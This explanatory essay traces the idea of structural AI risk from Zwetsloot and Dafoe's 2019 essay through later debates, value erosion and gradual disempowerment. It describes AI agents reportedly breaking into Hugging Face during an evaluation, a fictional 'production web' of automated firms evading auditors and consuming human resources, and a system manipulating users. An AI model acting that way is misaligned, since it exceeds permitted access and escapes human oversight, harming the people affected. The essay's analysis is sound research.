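# Structural risk from AI and the argument for gradual disempowerment

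## Accidents, misuse and structure: the 2019 argument

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm caused mainly by the incentives, institutions and competitive conditions that shape what people, firms and states do. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale University and an affiliate of the center. By then, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, Canada and France had launched an international panel modelled on the one for climate change, and the US Congress had created a national security commission on AI.

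In early 2019, people who worried about AI mostly divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Researchers try to reduce this risk by making systems more robust and easier to interpret. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious intent, such as faking video to disrupt politics or using a drone to bomb a target. Proposed remedies included reviewing AI research before publication to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands.

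Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or a societal system such as a market or a state, does what humans want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. Researchers argued in 2025 that this could happen even if each AI system does what its users ask, which raises the question of whether aligned AI is enough to prevent it.

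### From the last link to the whole chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe keep the categories of accident and misuse, but argue that both draw attention to the last link in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then focuses on the same link, with ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and technology can cause harm earlier in it by changing the choices that people face. A machine can work exactly as its makers intended, in the hands of people who mean no harm, and still push everyone towards riskier behaviour. In that case, improving only the actor at the end of the chain leaves the source of the danger in place, so governments also have to change the situation people face.

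The argument's first example is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's railways ran as planned and nobody misused them, but on one prominent interpretation they helped cause the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians dispute this. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued the strong version, that railway timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Ham retells Taylor's thesis in *War by train timetable*, though he notes that the trains, once moving, were difficult but not technically impossible to stop. A rival reading, in The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, puts the conflicting alliances first and treats the railways as a catalyst. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, a study of railway rivalry between France and Germany,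 makes the more modest claim that railways quickened international competition even if they did not lead directly to war.

Mitchell's version is enough for the general point, since in it a technology changed the conditions under which governments competed. The rival reading fits less well because, although alliances are also structure, it gives the technology only a secondary role. The case of 1914 is therefore better evidence that structure can matter than that a new technology can by itself make structure dangerous.

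The older misuse and accident perspectives both expect the danger to shrink if one agent changes. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or without access to the technology, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient or more competent engineer. The structural perspective examines how AI changes structure, and how structure changes the way AI is built and used. Social scientists contrast structure with agency, the choices and qualities of particular actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the assumption that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche. Holding back one skier does little good if the next one will start the same slide, so it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving.

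Their reasoning suggests a question, here called the one-actor test: would the risk stay about the same if one actor behaved better? A yes suggests that the risk is structural. The test is rough because the answer can depend on which actor is chosen and how narrowly the risk is described. Later writers disagree about whether structural risk is a separate category or only a way of looking at any risk.

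### How AI changes structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. States protect it by hiding submarines, moving missiles around and guarding their command systems. AI could undermine that protection by making it easier to collect and process data, so that a rival could track and perhaps destroy these forces. A state that feared for its forces would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

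AI would have raised the risk of the resulting war even if no AI was used on the battlefield and no system failed. The example also does well on the one-actor test. More careful engineers would not help, because the danger comes from tracking that works. It also would not help much if one government privately resolved never to strike first, because its rival could not see the resolution and would keep worrying. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write, however, that the scenario's plausibility "remains to be seen", and they offer it as an illustration that deserves attention.

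Cyber conflict follows a similar pattern. Many analysts fear that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. The economic examples get only a sentence in the essay, but they lie closer to the later argument about disempowerment:

- **Monopoly.** If AI brings increasing returns to scale, big companies gain an advantage over small ones.
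- **Labour displacement.** If AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour, employers will need fewer workers.
- **Loss of privacy.** If AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell, more firms will do so.

In each case firms respond sensibly to their incentives. An employer who declined to automate would save some jobs for a while, but would not change the wage and price pressures on everyone else. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe these mechanisms but give no data on how large the effects might be, leaving that empirical question to others.

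### How structure changes AI: the Uber crash

Structural pressures can also influence how AI systems are built and used. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Commentators first blamed brittle vision systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

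Fortune (2018) had already reported some of this from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Those findings were that the sensors observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the essay and partly supports the essay's account.

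The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarded her tracking history at each switch, and had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time required harder braking than its design allowed.

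The essay also treats two separate braking systems as one. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking. Volvo and Uber said this was off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, so Volvo's system probably could have saved her. Uber's own software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because Uber was concerned about false alarms.

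The essay's claim about motive is less well supported. The NTSB recorded technical reasons for both decisions. Evidence of commercial pressure comes from a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters spoke to seven current and former employees. They described a unit that was well behind its rivals, with leaders who wanted to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety" from this investigation. But in an email that the reporters saw, the engineers gave safety as their reason for suppressing emergency manoeuvres, since sudden moves could endanger other drivers. One employee observed that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The email does not rule out a commercial motive, since people under commercial pressure may well write down technical reasons. Still, Zwetsloot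 and Dafoe state as fact a motive that Business Insider presented as a possibility.

The NTSB's findings on staffing and safety management support a structural reading better than its findings on the brake do. In autumn 2017 Uber went from two operators per car to one, which it said let it put more test cars on the road. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. After the crash its engineers changed the radar frequencies, worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and had Volvo's braking active during tests by December 2018. The conflicts between the two systems were real, but Uber was able to resolve them within nine months once it had a strong enough reason.

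The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so better behaviour by one person would have been enough that night. It is less clear whether one person's behaviour would be enough to address the general risk. Humans are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so a different operator might have become distracted in the same way. The one actor could also be Uber itself, and the changes it made on its own did make its testing safer. It is fairly clear that one actor's better behaviour would not be enough only when the risk considered is automated testing across the industry, because as of the NTSB's report, Arizona still allowed other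 developers to test just as Uber had.

Only the operator was held criminally responsible for the collision. An Arizona prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). But the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

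### Policy conclusions and omissions

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve this pressure by binding every competitor to the same rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. Competing countries have no authority above them to impose such rules. The paper's example is autonomous weapons, which officials know to be accident-prone but might adopt anyway if an adversary's forces were already operating at machine speed.

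Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw two practical conclusions. The first is that the discussion, which already involved machine learning engineers, ethicists and experts on dual-use technology, should also include social scientists and historians, because they study how outcomes such as war and segregation come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

The other is to start building collective norms and institutions, since no single company or country can remove a pressure that acts on all of them. This is hard, because the parties must agree on the problem and on where to draw lines, and they need the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. The essay's precedents are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. In both cases rivals cooperated over a technology's side effects, though according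 to the essay such arrangements may hold only "for a while".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss humanity losing control of AI or influence over its own institutions anywhere in the essay. They do not mention alignment or existential risk. They present labour displacement as a bad economic outcome but do not connect lost jobs to a loss of political power.

A talk that Dafoe gave five weeks earlier gives a fuller idea of what the two had in mind. The programme in Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, places it on 5 January, at a conference in Puerto Rico on artificial general intelligence, the long-standing aim of building machines with broad, human-like abilities. In the slides, Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, sets eight "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse, and credits the work to Zwetsloot and himself:

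1. harms and benefits that are spread widely
2. great uncertainty
3. a problem that changes quickly
4. "irreversible achievements"
5. doubt about who is responsible
6. technology that many people can obtain and can use for good or ill
7. technical difficulty
8. incentives to compete

The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as "governance properties of AI", under a heading about why governing AI will not be easy. Competition, the item the essay relies on most, is only the last of them, although Dafoe adds elsewhere in the talk that rivalry between great powers makes many of AI's political problems worse. Several of the others, such as technical difficulty and unclear responsibility, are obstacles to good government more than incentives to take risks. Dafoe also lists alignment among the political challenges of near-term AI, next to privacy and fairness, so unfamiliarity does not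 explain its absence from the essay. "Irreversible achievements" comes nearest to the later fear of a permanent loss of influence, but the slide has no explanation of the phrase. Dafoe came closer to that fear in other work, with the idea of value erosion, in which competition pushes actors to trade something of value for competitive performance.

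## Is structural risk a category or a way of looking at risk?

Writers who build on the 2019 essay disagree about what makes a risk structural. Some treat structure as something to examine in any risk, including accidents and misuse. Others treat structural risk as a separate category and define it by who is to blame, whether anyone intended the harm, or how slowly the harm builds up. An AI company that treats structural risk as a separate category can leave the whole category out of a safety plan, as Google DeepMind did in 2025.

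### A question to ask about any risk

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, argues for treating structural risk as a perspective. In Clarke's account, taking a structural perspective means examining how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. Many of the post's points come from a talk by Zwetsloot, so it is a fairly good guide to what the 2019 authors meant.

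Since an analyst can do this for any risk, Clarke thinks it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how to divide effort between structural risk and other kinds. An analyst can still sensibly ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how far changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Half of Clarke's eight examples overlap with accidents or misuse. For example, researchers who need publications may release a language model that someone else uses to produce misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. The other four can occur without malice or incompetence. In one, companies and armies gradually hand control to more advanced AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. In the other three, AI weakens nuclear deterrence, makes surveillance more profitable, or gives big companies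 an advantage over small ones. Clarke concludes that these four risks are neither accidents nor misuse.

For the handover scenarios, that conclusion depends on a change in Clarke's definition of an accident. Clarke first defines accident risk as the risk of AI systems behaving in unintended ways, but later treats an accident as a case of incompetence. The handover scenarios come from stories about alignment failure, in which the systems end up behaving in ways nobody wanted, so by Clarke's first definition they are accidents with structural causes. The surveillance and monopoly examples support the conclusion better, because the technology in them works as its owners intend.

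Clarke accepts that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they say so and admit that the boundary is vague. In a later reply under the post, Clarke was less keen on the whole idea and called the abstraction "unnecessary/confusing". Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture, so it is unclear what would make a case "mostly" one of them.

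### Blame and intention

A year after the post, the machine learning researcher David Krueger made the kind of claim Clarke had advised against. He wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, and compared it to climate change. He also recommended Clarke's post as a primer. The two views are compatible if Krueger means that incentives are an important cause in most scenarios that could end in extinction.

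Krueger expects people to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. He writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He bases this argument on how people usually behave with dangerous technologies, and he gives no estimate to support his claim of a "large majority".

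Krueger mainly objects to the two older terms. Calling such a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone malicious intended it. He thinks negligence is the more likely cause, and that people who sort every risk into accident or misuse will overlook it.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, replied that "accident" can still imply plenty of blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there is a rhetorical case against "structural". He still thought it was often the better description, because people who hear about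 accidents tend to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when the developers' incentives push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction. Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns of extinction from AI is worried about people who want to cause it, so Byrnes needed a term for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not want. He also pointed out that the US president's commission on Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, used "accident" in its title but still assigned a lot of blame. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident.

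By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. His example was a war in which both sides use advanced AI and the fighting kills everyone. The systems do what their makers want, and neither side has to be a bad actor. He still kept a simpler division between systems that do what their designers intend and those that do not. Krueger doubted even that division, since neither side in the war intends to wipe out humanity.

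Much of this argument is about connotations, as Byrnes suspected at the time. But it also separates two questions that the word "accident" conflates: whether anyone wanted the outcome and whether anyone should have prevented it. Calling a risk structural answers neither, because a company can face strong competitive pressure and still be negligent. A commenter on Clarke's post suggested borrowing a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accidents. That scale is better than "structural" for assigning blame, but it doesn't help identify the pressures that lead one company after another to take the same risk.

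### A narrow category and a wide one

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, make accountability the basis of a whole taxonomy. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The answers give six types:

1. diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology
2. effects that are bigger than the creators expected
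3. effects that are worse than the creators expected
4. wilful indifference, where the creators do not care about the harm
5. weaponisation by criminals
6. weaponisation by states

Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe under diffusion of responsibility and give the 2010 "flash crash" as their real example. Interactions between many companies' trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

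The "production web", a fictional example, describes a loss that people cannot reverse. Competing companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and the software soon does most of the managers' work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people can. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Some companies keep human workers but cannot match their rivals' prices. Eventually, almost every company automates fully or closes.

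Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then trade increasingly with one another until, as a group, they need nothing from anyone else. They pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time it is clear that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and humanity has to agree on when and how to shut them down.

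This risk is clearly structural by the one-actor test, because the companies that behave better go out of business and the process continues. Because the story is fiction, it can show how such a process might work but gives no reason to think it likely. It also mixes competition with an alignment problem, since the software has learned objectives that turn out to be bad for people.

Diffusion of responsibility is a narrow category, and Critch and Russell put much of what worries Krueger under wilful indifference instead. In their story for that type, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by getting them to cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. The profit motive is a structural cause, but the company is still accountable.

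Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, draws the boundary much more widely. Kyle Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, divides structural risks into three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Social or economic conditions come before the danger, as when a race leads a company to release an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly.
- **Antecedent AI system causes.** An AI system comes before the danger, as when social media algorithms push users towards more extreme content.
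- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each reaction makes the next one worse. In Kilian's account, mistrust of China led the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, which created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

The feedback loops are the most useful addition, because they show how a pressure can grow without any new outside cause. But the classes cover almost everything. Kilian's examples of an AI system cause include using AI to design a bioweapon, which most analysts would call misuse. He calls structural risk a distinct category at the start of the paper, but later writes, citing Clarke, that it "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". He also credits both Krueger and Clarke with the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. That is close to Krueger's position, but Clarke rejects the question of whether most AI risks are structural.

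### Google DeepMind's two definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors but is not listed as a core contributor, so his name is only weak evidence that he contributed to its definition of structural risk.

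The paper covers four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, a short series of outputs causes harm, but the system did not know it would. The fourth area is structural risk, which the paper defines in two ways.

The extended abstract defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent them. This definition is close to the one-actor test. An accompanying diagram describes these harms as cases where "no single agent is at fault". Shah had noticed this connotation two years earlier.

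Section 4.4 defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over such a long period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. The lack of intent separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the slowness separates them from mistakes, which happen too quickly for society to change much.

Neither condition comes from the 2019 essay, although section 4.4 cites it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for structural causes behind harms that seem to be accidents or misuse, so an intended harm could still have a structural cause. They also did not require the harm to develop slowly. In their nuclear example, AI might take years to make the weapons vulnerable, but leaders in a crisis would have very little time. The flash crash fits the abstract's definition, since many companies' algorithms caused it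 together, but it ended far too quickly to fit section 4.4.

The examples in section 4.4 also go well beyond incentives. They include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, the loss of a sense of achievement at work, AI surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and the ethical treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. Another is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, for which Shah and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They add that these problems may or may not count as severe harm.

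Shah and colleagues leave these risks out of the plan. They argue that each one is likely to need its own approach, and that many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. They add that people may have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. But they expect better alignment techniques to help, because regulators could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

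This is a reasonable limit for a paper about technical methods, and the paper acknowledges that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. It groups risks by the remedies they call for, which makes structural risk a useful heading for dividing up work but a poor guide to causes. The limit also leaves Google DeepMind's plan without a remedy for gradual loss of control, and having "plenty of time" is reassuring only if somebody uses it to work on the problem.

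### "Systemic" risks in official reports

Official reports often have a similar third heading but call it "systemic". The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists effects on labour markets and on human autonomy among the systemic risks. Misuse and malfunction are causes of harm, whereas labour markets and autonomy are things that AI might harm. If a government deliberately used AI to reduce its citizens' autonomy, that would be both misuse and a systemic risk.

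Researchers classify AI risks in several other ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and defines systemic risk by its cause, the interaction of complex systems. It shows how hard risks are to sort by citing a collection of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit into any one category, from *The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., 2024). Slattery and colleagues added "race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "governance failure" as subcategories after trying out an early version of their classification on 100 risks. Competition is therefore one entry in their list, although it can also cause many of the others.

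The division into two is also still in use. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI could take power from humanity, while aligned AGI would give dangerous power to whoever controls it. They turn to social factors only near the end. On their account, aligned AGI becomes catastrophic through people with malicious or thoughtless goals, which hardly covers Byrnes's war or monopolies that nobody planned.

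### Two hard cases

Suppose that a developer cuts its safety testing to keep up with a rival, and the model it releases then causes serious harm that nobody wanted. The second case is real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The definitions sort the two cases as follows:

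| Definition | Testing cut to match a rival | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe; Clarke | An accident with a structural cause | An accident; any structural cause needs evidence about OpenAI's incentives |
| Krueger | Structural, and the developer is to blame | Structural if incentives explain the weak safeguards |
| Critch and Russell | Wilful indifference if the developer knew the danger, otherwise "worse than expected" | "Bigger than expected", or wilful indifference if OpenAI knew the danger |
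| Kilian | An antecedent structural cause, almost exactly his own example | An antecedent structural cause if competition weakened the safeguards |
| Shah and colleagues, abstract | Structural only if careful testing by this developer would not have prevented the harm | Not structural if better safeguards at OpenAI would have prevented it |
| Shah and colleagues, section 4.4 | Misalignment or a mistake, unless the race itself counts as the cause | Misalignment if the agents knowingly acted against OpenAI's intent |

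The case of the skipped tests counts as structural risk under some definitions but not others, because it has both a structural cause and an obvious culprit. The developer could have prevented harm from this one model by testing it properly. But one careful developer may do little to reduce the risk that some company will release a dangerous model, because its rival is still under pressure to hurry. The Uber crash raised the same difficulty.

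Shah and colleagues run into this problem when they discuss mistakes. They warn that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the danger, which is nearly the same as the 2019 essay's example of autonomous weapons. They classify this case as a mistake because of how the harm would happen, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it structural because of why anyone would take the risk.

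If the attack was foreseeable, as California alleges, Krueger has a good reason not to call it an accident. But the state also alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which implies that better behaviour by one company could have prevented the attack. That counts against calling the attack structural under the definition in Google DeepMind's abstract. If competition led OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, the attack would have a structural cause, but that alone would not excuse the company.

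## How competition can erode human values and influence

Dafoe studied how competition shapes history before he wrote about AI. His doctoral research led to a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss the view. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with a will of its own. Later historians and sociologists looked closely at particular inventions and found that they came about through the choices of people with rival ideas.

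Dafoe thought both groups could be right, but at different scales. Over a few years people can choose freely, but over centuries a way of life needs resources and has to withstand its neighbours. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology "merely opens the door", and answered that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but then it must adopt the technology too or lose resources to the rival.

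His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the skill. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could from the West.

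Japan's case shows that a country can refuse a technology alone for a very long time if it has some protection. Japan had the sea, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. Competition did force Japan to change, but the change was not clearly for the worse, since many people would not miss a feudal order with samurai at the top.

### From safety to anything of value

In *AI Governance*, an essay mainly for people concerned with the long-term future, Dafoe (2020) connected structural risk to existential risk. People who worried about existential risk from AI usually imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans, taking power. Dafoe agreed that this could be enough for a catastrophe but argued that one could also happen without it. He also asked readers to imagine a world of many AI systems and services, none dominant, and to think of AI as a general purpose technology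 like electricity. On either view, the danger can come from structure. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change, although it is hard to blame any one person or group for them.

Dafoe calls some structural changes existential risk factors, meaning that they make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, much as smoking raises the risk of cancer. Value erosion could do lasting damage more directly. Dafoe writes that, in the long run, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values.

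He developed the idea in *AI Governance*, Dafoe's chapter at the start of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024). The chapter cites the 2019 essay and presents value erosion as a generalisation of the structural risk that comes from racing. The essay, the chapter and the interview together give this argument:

1. In a high-stakes contest, competition pushes actors to trade safety for performance.
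2. It pushes them in the same way to give up anything else of value that costs performance.
3. An actor that refuses alone eventually has to give in, or loses its resources to rivals.
4. The thing of value therefore declines, unless a rule or institution binds all the competitors.

The argument that competition erodes safety extends to other values only where protecting them puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Competition may instead help privacy if a company wins business by protecting its customers' data. Dafoe lists privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as values that competition may already be eroding, but he says only that these "could" be examples and offers evidence only for the last. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". This is evidence that the company saw foreign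 competition as a useful argument against regulation, but not that competition forced the United States to tolerate Facebook's dominance.

A better example from the interview is Britain's electricity supply. The country once had many local power plants, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its idea of democracy because communities controlled them. It moved to a national grid when the local system became too expensive. People seem to have kept something they valued for a while and then given it up for efficiency.

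Dafoe credits the general idea to three earlier writers, though he gives each of them little more than a clause:

- **Nick Bostrom**, a philosopher, discussed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Dafoe cites him for the possibility that competition could entrench "impoverished values and forms of life".
- **Paul Christiano**, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Dafoe takes from him the phrase "greedy patterns", but does not explain it.
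- **Robin Hanson**, an economist, described in *The Age of Em* (2016) a world where evolved machine agents have displaced humans economically. In Dafoe's summary, most value that does not help in market competition disappears, and at no single moment does a superintelligence take over.

Hanson's scenario comes closest to gradual disempowerment, because people lose their economic role without a coup or sudden disaster. Dafoe adds a connection between such distant outcomes and an ordinary trade-off that companies and governments already face.

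### An illustration with two firms

A small difference in performance can have a large effect over time. Suppose two firms start with equal output. One has people check its AI systems' decisions and grows by 5% a year. The other drops these checks and grows by 8%. After *t* years, the share of their combined output that comes from the firm with human oversight is 1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 1.08^*t*).

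| Years | Output with oversight | Output without oversight | Share with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 43% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 46.9 | 20% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2,199.8 | 6% |

The careful firm never shrinks, and after 50 years it is more than 11 times its original size, so people oversee far more production than at the start. Whether anything has eroded depends on what people value. If they want a good supply of carefully made products, they are better off than before. For influence over the economy as a whole, the firm's share matters more, and it has fallen from half to a fifth.

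A rule that requires oversight at both firms keeps all of their output under human oversight. But after 50 years the two firms together produce about 60% less than they would have without the rule, which gives each firm a reason to seek an exemption. The rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If a third firm of the same size operates abroad without oversight and grows by 8% a year, the two regulated firms' share of the three firms' total output falls from two thirds to one third in 50 years.

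Customers could help too, by paying more for products made under human oversight. If this adds three percentage points to the careful firm's growth, the firms stay equal. If it adds only one point, the careful firm's share still falls to about 28% after 50 years. This also depends on people doing much of the buying. In Critch and Russell's production web story, automated companies trade mostly with each other, so human customers have little effect.

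The illustration also assumes that the gap in growth lasts for decades, but dropping oversight might lead to expensive failures. If the firm that dropped oversight had a 2.8% chance of complete ruin each year, the two firms would have about the same output on average.

### How much risk would rational rivals accept?

The Handbook chapter also considers how far two rivals would go if they understood the danger. Dafoe uses a war of attrition, a game in which both sides keep raising the cost or risk until one gives up. He treats it as equivalent to an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. Under typical simplifying assumptions, each side spends on average a third of what it expects the prize to be worth.

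In a simple version of the auction, each player privately values the prize at some amount *v*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best strategy is to bid *v*²/2. If the rival follows this strategy and a player bids *w*²/2, the player wins with probability *w*, so the expected gain is *vw* − *w*²/2, which is largest when *w* equals *v*. Players therefore spend 1/6 on average, a third of the prize's average value of 1/2.

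Dafoe applies this to a race for powerful AI. If a leader thinks winning would be as much better than the present as nuclear war would be worse, then by Dafoe's reasoning the leader should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. He finds some comfort in this because rational leaders would at least stop before disaster became certain.

But the model gives a third as an average, whereas Dafoe uses it as a limit. In the simple version above, a player who values the prize at 1 bids half of that. The result also depends on each side's uncertainty about how much the other wants the prize. If both know the prize is worth the same to each of them, then in the standard solution each bids a random amount between zero and that value. On average, each spends half the prize's value, so together they spend all of it.

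Dafoe warns that a real race could be much worse than the one he models. Leaders might be overconfident, or care about winning for its own sake. They would face risks that nobody has experienced, and might not be able to see how much risk the other side was taking. If each side believed that its own AI was safer than its rival's, each might take more risks in response to recklessness it had only imagined in the other. Dafoe thinks it would usually help to make leaders better at estimating risk, or to make it easier for them to drop out of the race, though a rival might then become more ambitious.

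The model applies to a race that ends with a winner, but market competition has no final prize and no obvious stopping point. The one-third figure is therefore little help in estimating how far values might erode.

### Why did earlier technology improve people's lives?

Firms and states have competed for centuries, yet people's lives have mostly improved over the past two hundred years, which is a serious objection to the value erosion argument. Dafoe answers that not every technological revolution was good for people. He told 80,000 Hours that the median person's health and welfare probably declined after the move to farming.

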